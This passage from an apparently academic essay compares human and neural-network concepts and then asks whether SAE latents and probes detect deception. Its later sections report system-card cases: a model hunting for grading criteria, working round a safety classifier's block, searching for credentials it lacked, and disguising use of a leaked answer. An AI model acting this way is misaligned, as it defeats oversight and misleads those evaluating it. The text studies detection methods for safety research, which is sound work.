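The ratings are the most informative result because placing a cheetah near the top for speed and in the middle for size requires some of the detail that people associate with cheetahs, whereas sorting it with the animals requires only a coarse category. On conceptual role theories, the ratings are evidence for a shared concept.

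On the odd-one-out task, the model did worst when people had based their choices mainly on colour or texture. Xu and colleagues compare this with evidence that people blind from birth learn about colour mainly by inference, and know it differently from sighted people. Ciaccio and Rinaldi (2025), in *Refining the multimodality of semantic representations*, note that people can acquire concepts from language alone as well as through their senses and actions. A concept of red learned only from text could therefore still be human-like, though it may be closer to a blind person's than to a sighted person's. This is another reason to specify whose concept a feature is supposed to match.

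Xu and colleagues acknowledge that a model may not draw on these representations when it writes ordinary text, a limitation that matters for Harding's criterion of use. The model's task was to supply a word that fits a description, which may produce a tidier representation than the model normally uses.

### Compression and typical birds

Chen Shani and colleagues reached a less favourable conclusion in *From Tokens to Thoughts* (2025). They started from the idea that categories save effort by discarding detail. Calling a robin a bird is shorter than describing it, but loses what distinguishes it from a penguin. They scored a way of grouping items by

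L = complexity + β × distortion

where complexity is the information needed to say which group an item belongs to, distortion is how far items lie from the centre of their group, and β sets the balance between them. With eight birds in two equal groups, for example, the complexity is 1 bit. With four equal groups it rises to 2 bits, but each bird can lie closer to the centre of its group, so the distortion falls.

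Shani and colleagues compared groups formed from language models' representations of words with categories from classic psychological experiments. The models' groups matched the broad human categories fairly well, but the models only weakly reflected how typical of its category people judged each item to be. For example, people consider a robin a more typical bird than a penguin. The models' groups scored better on efficiency than the human categories. They conclude that models favour compression, while people keep distinctions that are useful in varied situations, even if this makes their categories less efficient.

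The typicality result is stronger evidence of a difference in concepts than the efficiency result, particularly on prototype theories. The efficiency result depends on how distance is measured. If the distances come from a model's own representations, groups made by clustering those representations have a built-in advantage. People might sort birds by diet or behavior, which would raise the measured distortion wherever the model's distances reflect something else.

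### Why the results seem to conflict

These studies appear to reach conflicting conclusions: that networks have human-like concepts, that they only approximate them, and that they organise categories on different principles. Much of the disagreement arises because the studies measured different things.

In all of these comparisons, networks and people agree on broad categories such as animals and food, and differ mainly on detail within those categories. Comparisons between vision and language models showed the same pattern. A network will therefore seem more like people when tested on whether it separates dogs from furniture than when tested on which dogs it treats as typical.

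The studies also differed in whether they used a model's answers, its activations or the numbers it stores for each word. Du and colleagues compared answers with activations in two open models. In Qwen2-VL, which accepts pictures, similarities based on the model's answers had a correlation of 0.70 with human ones, while those based on its activations had a correlation of 0.42. But the activations came from the part that processes images, before the language part had contributed, so the gap doesn't show that the model as a whole represents objects differently from people. In Llama 3.1, the two correlations were almost the same, at 0.51 and 0.49. The studies also gave the models different amounts of context. The first version of Shani and colleagues' study used the fixed list of numbers that a model stores for each word, so a single list for "bat" covers both the animal and the sports equipment.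 Xu and colleagues used activations computed after the model had processed a full description and several examples.

Another possibility is that a network has the right information but gives it the wrong importance. Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues (2022), in *Human alignment of neural network representations*, found that a vision network's size and design had almost no effect on how well it matched human choices, while its training data and objective mattered much more. They also fitted a linear transformation, which can stretch some directions and shrink others, to the human choices in one dataset, and this substantially improved the match on two others. The networks therefore already contained much of the information needed to predict the choices. Similarly, the stretched network in the previous section placed the dog nearest the car, although it had lost no information about dogs.

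Further training can also reduce the mismatch. In *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*, a vision model trained on the THINGS choices predicted 61.7 per cent of the held-out choices, against a ceiling of 66.7 per cent. The differences that Mahner and colleagues found in VGG-16 are therefore not inherent to neural networks.

Theories of concepts disagree about whether a difference in importance changes the concept. For Fodor, a state that carries information about dogs can be the concept "dog" however similar dogs and wolves are in the rest of the network. On a prototype theory, the weights given to features help decide what counts as a dog, so changing them changes the concept.

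### Patterns that people do not use

A network whose "animal" dimension also responds to mesh could have a poor version of a human concept. Better evidence of non-human content would be a pattern that the network uses successfully and people don't use at all. Adversarial examples were the first well-known candidates. In a 2014 case that Freiesleben describes, adding noise too faint for people to see made an image classifier label a panda as a gibbon.

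Researchers at first tended to regard such errors as defects. Andrew Ilyas and colleagues challenged this in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), with an experiment that worked as follows:

1. Take a photograph of a dog and alter it slightly, so that a trained classifier labels it "cat".
2. Add the altered photograph to a new training set with the label "cat". To a person it still looks like a dog, so the label seems wrong.
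3. Do the same for many other photographs and classes.
4. Train a new network on this set alone and test it on ordinary photographs with their correct labels.

The new network classified the ordinary photographs far more accurately than chance. It had never seen a recognisable cat labelled "cat", so it must have learned something from the alterations that also occurs in real photographs of cats. Ilyas and colleagues concluded that classifiers use some predictive patterns that people don't notice.

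Freiesleben gives the example of a fine texture typical of sweaters. It is a reliable sign of a sweater, but people rarely need it because they can recognise the shape from further away. The texture is less exotic than invisible noise, since people could learn to look for it. So people may be able to understand a pattern even if they don't use it for a task.

Cameron Buckner asked in 2020 whether the patterns are artefacts or unfamiliar natural kinds. A natural kind, such as a chemical element, is a category that exists independently of human goals and supports scientific inferences. An artefact is a by-product of the way an instrument works. Lens flare, for instance, can help predict where the sun was when a photograph was taken, but the flare was not in the landscape. A pattern in a classifier could likewise predict "cat" because of how cameras capture pictures of cats, how files store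 them or how the network processes them.

Success on new photographs can't show whether a feature is a natural kind or an artefact, because the same artefact would occur in them too. A natural kind should also support predictions that the network was not trained to make. If a pattern in medical scans predicted both a diagnosis and how patients respond to treatment, across scanners from different manufacturers, we would have more reason to think it corresponded to something in the body. Ilyas and colleagues' experiment did not test for predictions of this kind, so it shows that the information is real but not what it corresponds to.

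Freiesleben thinks adversarial examples also show that networks fail to rank features properly. Even if a panda's fur has a texture typical of gibbons, its shape should count for more. On this interpretation, part of the difference between networks and people is in how they weight features, as in the similarity studies, and not in unfamiliar content. He nevertheless speculates that there are far more concepts useful for prediction than people use, and reports that Boge also accepts that networks may develop proxies for scientific concepts nobody has yet.

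### Learning chess concepts from AlphaZero

AlphaZero is a good place to look for such concepts because it learned chess by playing against itself, without studying human games. Any overlap between its concepts and human ones therefore can't come from copying people. It also plays better than any person, so its unfamiliar concepts might well be useful.

Lisa Schut and colleagues searched for them in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023). They compared the line of play that AlphaZero's search preferred in a position with a worse alternative, and looked for a direction v that satisfied

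v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻

where z⁺ is an activation from the preferred line and z⁻ one from the alternative. The reading along such a direction is higher when play goes the way AlphaZero prefers. They also required v to have few non-zero entries.

Many directions could satisfy this condition by accident or stand for ideas that chess players already have, so the researchers filtered them for teachability and novelty. To test teachability, they trained a weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that scored highly on a direction, and kept the direction if this version then chose better moves in new positions of the same type. For novelty, they kept directions that activations from AlphaZero's own games could reconstruct better than activations from human games could.

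Four leading grandmasters then took part in a three-stage study. They first chose moves in positions that represented the concepts. Next they saw AlphaZero's lines for the same positions, with no explanation in words. Finally they chose moves in new positions that represented the same concepts. All four did better in the final stage than in the first.

This test is more demanding than asking someone to label a list of examples, because the grandmasters had to apply what they had learned to new positions. Unlike labelling, it is also tied to how the network plays, since the directions came from AlphaZero's choices between moves. If what the grandmasters learned corresponds to a direction, the direction captures something general about chess and is not just an artefact of the network.

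But with only four participants, the result could be luck. If each had been equally likely to improve or get worse, all four would have improved one time in 16. They might also have learned a general lesson instead of the particular concept, such as that AlphaZero plays for long-term activity over material. Researchers could check this by teaching players one concept and testing them on positions from another. If the players improved just as much on the untaught concept, they probably learned the general lesson.

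The filters also limit what the study can show about how alien AlphaZero's concepts are. Schut and colleagues discarded directions that they couldn't teach to another network, and these may include the ones people would find hardest. The study shows that some concepts were new to experts yet learnable, but it doesn't estimate how many are beyond people. "Non-human" can also be a temporary description, because under Freiesleben's definition a concept becomes human once one grandmaster can use it and discuss it effectively.

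### New words for what models represent

In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025), John Hewitt, Robert Geirhos and Been Kim argue that people and models have different concepts, so researchers who use only existing words will describe models inaccurately. They propose coining words for machine concepts that people need to learn and for human concepts that people want to teach machines. A good word should be general enough to reuse and specific enough to convey something precise.

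The researchers demonstrated the idea by adding new words to a language model's vocabulary. A model stores a list of numbers for each token, and they trained only the list for each new word. Every other weight stayed the same, so the new words could only draw on abilities the model already had. One word controlled the length of the model's answers, and another made the answers more varied.

But length and variety are familiar ideas, so the demonstration mainly shows that people can give a model a precise word for something they already understand. The other half of the proposal, teaching people a word for an unfamiliar machine concept, is harder. The AlphaZero study comes closer to doing this, although the grandmasters learned from examples rather than from words.

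A new word can also hide the disjunction problem. Researchers who call the "dog" latent "dox" avoid claiming that it represents dogs, but they still have to say whether activity on a fox is correct. If "dox" just means "whatever activates this latent", the latent's activity can never be wrong, and the word explains nothing. The word would be more informative if people could learn it from some examples, use it to predict the latent's activity and effects on new inputs, and identify cases where the network had misapplied it.

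## How the disputes change the reading of a safety result

Suppose a company is testing a language model before release. The model tells a user that a financial report contains no errors, and a latent labelled "deception" is active while the model writes the answer. This activity has at least four possible explanations, which call for different responses from the company's safety team.

### Four readings of one activation

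The most serious possibility is that the model is deceiving the user. On the standard philosophical definition, which Williams and colleagues cite, deceiving someone means intentionally causing them to form a false belief. Lying means asserting something false that one doesn't believe. People can deceive without lying, as when a footballer feints or a seller leaves out an important fact. They also say false things in jokes, fiction and role play, or by mistake, without deceiving anyone.

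The model may instead be using the concept of deception, for example to check whether the report misleads investors or to reject a possible answer that would mislead the user. A person can deceive someone without thinking about deception, and the reverse is also true. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Chalmers, 2025) makes a similar point about a latent in Claude 3 Sonnet labelled "sycophancy". A model can flatter its users without having the concept of sycophancy, so the latent may track a trait of the model rather than a concept it uses.

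The latent may also detect nothing more than text about deception. If the report concerns an accounting scandal, words such as "fraud" and "conceal" could activate it whether or not the model is deceiving anyone.

Finally, the label may be only a useful predictor, as an instrumentalist would treat it. It then means that the latent was more active on deceptive answers than on honest ones in past tests. This implies that the latent will work about as well on similar answers, but implies nothing about other kinds. The other three readings do make predictions about new inputs:

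| What the model does | If the latent shows that the model is deceiving | If it is the concept of deception | If it detects text about deception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurately summarises an article about fraud | Inactive | Active | Active |
| Misleads a user by leaving out a fact, in neutral words | Active | Active only if the model represents its answer as misleading | Inactive |
| Explains why a character is angry, in a story that implies a trick without naming it | Inactive | Active, and removing it makes the explanation worse | Inactive, or active with no effect on the explanation |
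| Makes an honest mistake | Inactive | Inactive | Inactive |

The article about fraud tests whether the latent needs actual deception to activate. The story distinguishes a concept from a text detector, because only a concept should help with the explanation. The honest mistake tests whether the latent just responds to false statements. If the latent fits none of the columns but still does well on the original kind of test, it is only a useful predictor.

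Real results can be hard to sort in this way. *43 SAE features differentiate concealment from confession*, a post on the forum LessWrong, studied a model that Anthropic had trained to deceive. It found 43 latents whose activity differed between answers that concealed something and answers that confessed it, after a correction for the number of latents tested. The difference disappeared when measured over the whole conversation instead of just the model's answers. A comparison with the model before its deceptive training suggested that some of these latents reflected existing language patterns. Concealing and confessing use different words, so a latent that responds to denials or apologies could pass the statistical test without representing deception.

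### From a concept to a belief or a goal

If latents for "deceive" and "user" are active together, the model could be representing "deceive the user" or "don't deceive the user". Researchers therefore need to know which proposition the concepts form, as well as which concepts are active. Chalmers makes this point with the example of "kill humans" and "don't kill humans".

Even if a latent represents a proposition, that doesn't show that the model believes the proposition or intends to make it true. If the proposition is "the user will think the report is sound", the model might predict it, want it, or suppose it for the sake of argument. Philosophers call states such as belief, desire and supposition propositional attitudes.

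Chalmers proposes a research programme, propositional interpretability, that would explain AI systems in terms of propositional attitudes. Its long-term aim is "thought logging", in which a second system records the first system's most important attitudes as they change. For a chess program, the log might contain the goal of winning, a judgement with probability 0.8 that moving the queen to f8 will win, and the resulting goal of making that move. He allows for generalised attitudes that don't require a mind, so even a thermostat can have the goal of keeping a room at 70 degrees.

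Present methods provide only parts of such a log. An SAE can list active concepts without anyone choosing them in advance, but it doesn't show how they combine. In 2024, Feng and colleagues used one probe for names, another for countries and a third to detect which name belonged with which country. Together, the probes could recover propositions such as "Greg lives in Italy". Chalmers finds this suggestive but far from open-ended. He also notes that neither probes nor SAEs clearly extend to goals, which researchers most need to know to identify deception. A model's goals sometimes appear in its written reasoning, but that reasoning is often an inaccurate account of how the model reached its answer.

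### What would show belief and intention

If the model is lying about the financial report, it must believe the report has errors. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) set four conditions for an internal state to count as belief-like. They look for a state that marks sentences as true or false and that the model uses in choosing its output. A state can meet each condition to a greater or lesser degree.

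The state must be accurate on subjects where the model probably knows the answer. But a probe can be accurate on its test data without detecting truth. Azaria and Mitchell trained probes that could tell true sentences from false ones, but their data contained no negations. When Herrmann and Levinstein added sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80 per cent to between 40 and 60 per cent. A probe could also be detecting another property that tends to coincide with truth in test data, such as being easy to verify online.

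The state must also be coherent, which means it should respect logic and not change when a statement is rephrased. If it marks "Paris is in France" as true, it should mark "Paris is not in France" as false. Researchers can check this even when they don't know the facts. Nobody knows whether the Milky Way has an even number of stars, but a coherent state wouldn't mark both "even" and "odd" as true.

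Uniformity requires that researchers can read the state the same way across subjects, such as cities and numbers. Otherwise, they can't use it to find out what a model believes on subjects where they don't already know the answer. The evidence is somewhat unfavourable, since Marks and Tegmark found that the direction for truth seemed to differ even between affirmative and negative statements about cities.

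Finally, the model must use the state as a belief. Suppose a model advises someone to take an umbrella in the rain. If researchers shift its representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards "false", its advice should get worse. Use of a belief is harder to test than use of grammatical information, because a belief's effect on behavior depends on the model's aims. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that true beliefs would help a model deceive as well as tell the truth.

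A state that met these conditions could show that the model takes the financial report to contain errors while saying that there are none. That argument rests on the state about the report, and the latent labelled "deception" adds little to it.

Showing that a model intends to deceive requires separate evidence. Chalmers describes a principle by which a system desires something, roughly, if it acts in ways that would bring that thing about if its beliefs were true. This suggests testing for deceptive intent by varying how the prompt describes the user. If the model intends the user to trust the report, it should change its tactics when the user is a sceptical accountant or has already found one of the errors. We would not expect this change from a model that has only learned to call reports sound.

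Some researchers would call a model deceptive if it persistently gives answers that users predictably misunderstand, whether or not it intends to mislead them. Williams and colleagues reply that the plan to detect deception from a model's internal states assumes a definition that depends on those states. Under the looser definition, researchers could identify deception by studying the answers and their effects on users.

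### How Anthropic words its claims

AI companies publish documents called system cards, which describe a new model's abilities and risks. In its 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic reported using SAE latents to monitor the model during training. The method had five steps:

1. Build pairs of texts that differ in whether a concept is present, and use them to find latents for concepts on a list that included deception, unsafe behaviour and distress.
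2. Sample transcripts from training and record each latent's highest value in each transcript.
3. Flag a transcript if that value is in the top 1 per cent compared with a reference set.
4. Have Claude sort the flagged transcripts into groups, and discard groups in which the model was only reading about the concept or writing fiction about it.
5. Filter the rest for concerning behaviour, and have people review the worst groups.

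Discarding the reading and fiction groups makes the flags more useful, but the need to discard them shows that these latents respond to text about a concept as well as to the model's own conduct. Flags can also be common by chance. If a team monitored 50 latents that activated independently of one another, about 40 per cent of ordinary transcripts would set off at least one. Anthropic presents its published cases as a few examples out of many more, so they don't show how often a flag identified a real problem.

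In one case, a latent labelled "strategic manipulation" was active while the model searched the file system for information about how its task would be scored. It eventually found the grading criteria. Anthropic offers such cases as evidence that monitoring latents can help find misaligned behaviour during training. The episode fits that claim about usefulness, but it doesn't show deception, because the search wasn't an attempt to give anyone a false belief.

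In another case, the wording goes further beyond the evidence. The model had to delete some files, but a bug had left it without a deletion tool, so it emptied them instead. A latent labelled "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" was active while it considered doing this. The card raises the concern that training on the episode could teach the model to ignore an implied restriction, "which the model internally represents as morally wrong". That wording attributes a moral judgement to the model, but the evidence given for this case is the latent's label and when it was active. This shows at most that the model was applying a concept related to guilt. The latent might instead have responded to the apologetic tone of a plan to do something other than what the user asked.

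Anthropic was more careful about a third case. A safety classifier stopped the model from writing a dangerous permissions setting into a script. The model agreed with the decision, then planned to let the user add the setting when starting the script. Latents labelled for evasion and secrecy were active, although the text mentioned neither. Anthropic also used an "activation verbaliser", a version of the model trained to describe activations in words. The verbaliser can invent details, but its descriptions suggested that the model regarded the workaround as legitimate. In the card, Anthropic concludes that the latents indicate the circumvention of a check, "but not that [the model] thinks circumvention is wrong".

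This conclusion separates a concept from an attitude, as Chalmers recommends. The case also counts against the simplest version of the text-detector reading, because the text didn't mention secrecy. But a latent could have learned that certain patterns of code often accompany evasion, so the case would be stronger if removing the latents had changed the plan.

Anthropic ran such an experiment on a latent labelled "unsafe and risky code". In the original transcript, an early version of the model had searched for login credentials it lacked. Amplifying the latent often made the model stop, describe the task as unsafe and refuse. If the latent were an intention to do risky things, amplifying it should have made the model search more. Suppressing the latent also reduced the searching, but the model then pursued the task by ordinary means without considering the risky step. In some other situations,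 moderate amplification increased the bad behaviour and stronger amplification reduced it. Anthropic infers that such latents carry both the idea of the action and a negative connotation. These results fit a concept better than an intention, since the idea of a risky action can lead a model either to take it or to reject it.

The best evidence of actual deception in the card comes from a model that accidentally saw an answer it was not supposed to read. It submitted the answer without disclosing this and widened the stated margin of error, reasoning in writing that the range should look "tight but not implausibly tight". The model's conduct and written reasoning both suggest that it was trying to make the answer look like an honest estimate. The activity of latents for avoiding suspicion and for strategic manipulation is consistent with that interpretation, but the interpretation would be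 persuasive without it.

No worrying latents were active when the model wrote the search that revealed the answer, and Anthropic also took this as a sign that the search was an accident. In another case, the verbaliser's output suggested that the model was thinking about how it would be graded, but no latent for this was active. Anthropic suspected that its SAE might be too small to have learned one. The SAE might also have failed to learn the worrying latents that would have been active during the search, so their absence is weaker evidence of an accident.

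### Latents compared with plain probes

If a safety team only wants a detector, it can train a probe on deceptive and honest answers without using an SAE. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) compared probes trained on latents with other methods on a large set of classification tasks. The advantages that earlier work had reported for latents proved "illusory" against stronger alternatives. Probes trained on latents also performed poorly when the test data differed from the training data. The paper mentions another 2025 study in which a modified method using latents did better on safety data, but that study compared it only with probes that read a single token.

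Moustafa, Feser and Mai made the comparison for deception in *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026). They trained probes on 1,000 examples involving fabrication, omission and exaggeration, then tested them on four other kinds of lie. One set of probes used the activations of Gemma-2-27B directly, and the other used the 131,072 latents of an SAE trained on the same layer. The table shows results for a simple linear probe, measured by the area under the ROC curve, as in AxBench's detection tests. Guessing scores 0.5 on this measure.

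| Kind of lie | Probe on activations | Probe on latents |
|---|---|---|
| Convincing the user of something false about itself, such as that it is human | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Denying that it knows the user's gender | 0.51 | 0.46 |
| Choosing a wrong answer to a question in a harmful context | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| Denying that it has hazardous knowledge | 0.35 | 0.31 |

Neither method worked well, and the latents gave no clear advantage. Both scored much higher, from 0.61 to 0.92, when Moustafa and colleagues trained and tested a probe on the same kind of lie, using activations recorded after they had asked the model whether its last answer was deceptive. Activations can therefore carry information that separates lies from honest answers, but a probe trained on other lies may not detect it. The study tested SAE latents at only one layer and reported no tests of statistical significance.

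It also doesn't directly test the latents' labels. Each probe could combine any of the latents, but a safety team monitoring one latent labeled "deception" relies on that latent alone. On a new kind of lie, the single latent could do better or worse than the combination.

The names given to probes raise the same questions as the names given to features. *Telling FIBS* (2026) claims in its full title that probes "catch unverbalized deception", but it trained them to detect falsehood, using activations from six layers. Whether such a probe detects deception depends on whether its training and test data include enough false statements that aren't deceptive.

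### Is reliable prediction enough?

A safety team might reply that it doesn't need a theory of content, because a latent that reliably indicates deception would be useful whatever it represents, just as a smoke alarm is.

This reply is right about some of the philosophical disputes. For example, whether a chance duplicate of a trained network would have content can't affect any prediction about safety, because the duplicate and the original would behave identically.

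But a detector is only known to be reliable on the kinds of cases used to test it, and a safety team also needs it to work on cases nobody anticipated. Moustafa and colleagues found a failure of this kind in another model, Mistral-Small-3.1-24B, when they tested their probes on answers in which the model falsely denied having hazardous knowledge. A simple linear probe scored about 0.14, which means that it gave honest answers a higher deception score than false denials about 86 per cent of the time.

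Moustafa and colleagues suggest that the model represents a direct fabrication and a false denial of knowledge in opposite ways. The probe may instead have learned to detect something other than deception, such as confident claims about the world. Such claims are rare in a false denial but may be common in an honest answer about hazardous knowledge. Either way, relying on the name "deception" led to a wrong prediction about the new cases.

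The team could sensibly respond by testing on more kinds of lie, and hypotheses about what the latent represents would help it choose which kinds to try. If the latent might detect text about deception, the team should test it on honest articles about fraud. If it might detect confident claims, the team should test it on evasive answers. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, hold that explanations in the field should be causal and falsifiable. A label is falsifiable only if it rules out some results, and "whatever predicted deception in our tests" rules out very little about new cases.

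Chalmers answers a related objection, that researchers could in principle predict everything an AI system does from its algorithm, without mentioning beliefs or goals. He accepts that such predictions might often be more accurate, but people would find them hard to understand, and they would not give the system's reasons or show what different cases have in common. What cases have in common also matters for detectors. A fabricated figure, an omitted fact and a false denial may share little except that the model is trying to mislead someone, so there is no reason to expect a detector that tracks only their wording to work on all three.

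A detector also has to predict the right property. Williams and colleagues imagine three mechanisms that conceal information. One hides a model's ability to write malicious software from regulators, another withholds the home addresses of public figures, and the third withholds a diagnosis from someone with chest pain and tells them to seek emergency care. A detector for concealment could flag all three with perfect accuracy, but developers should remove only the first. To tell it apart from the others, they would need to know what the model is concealing, from whom and why.
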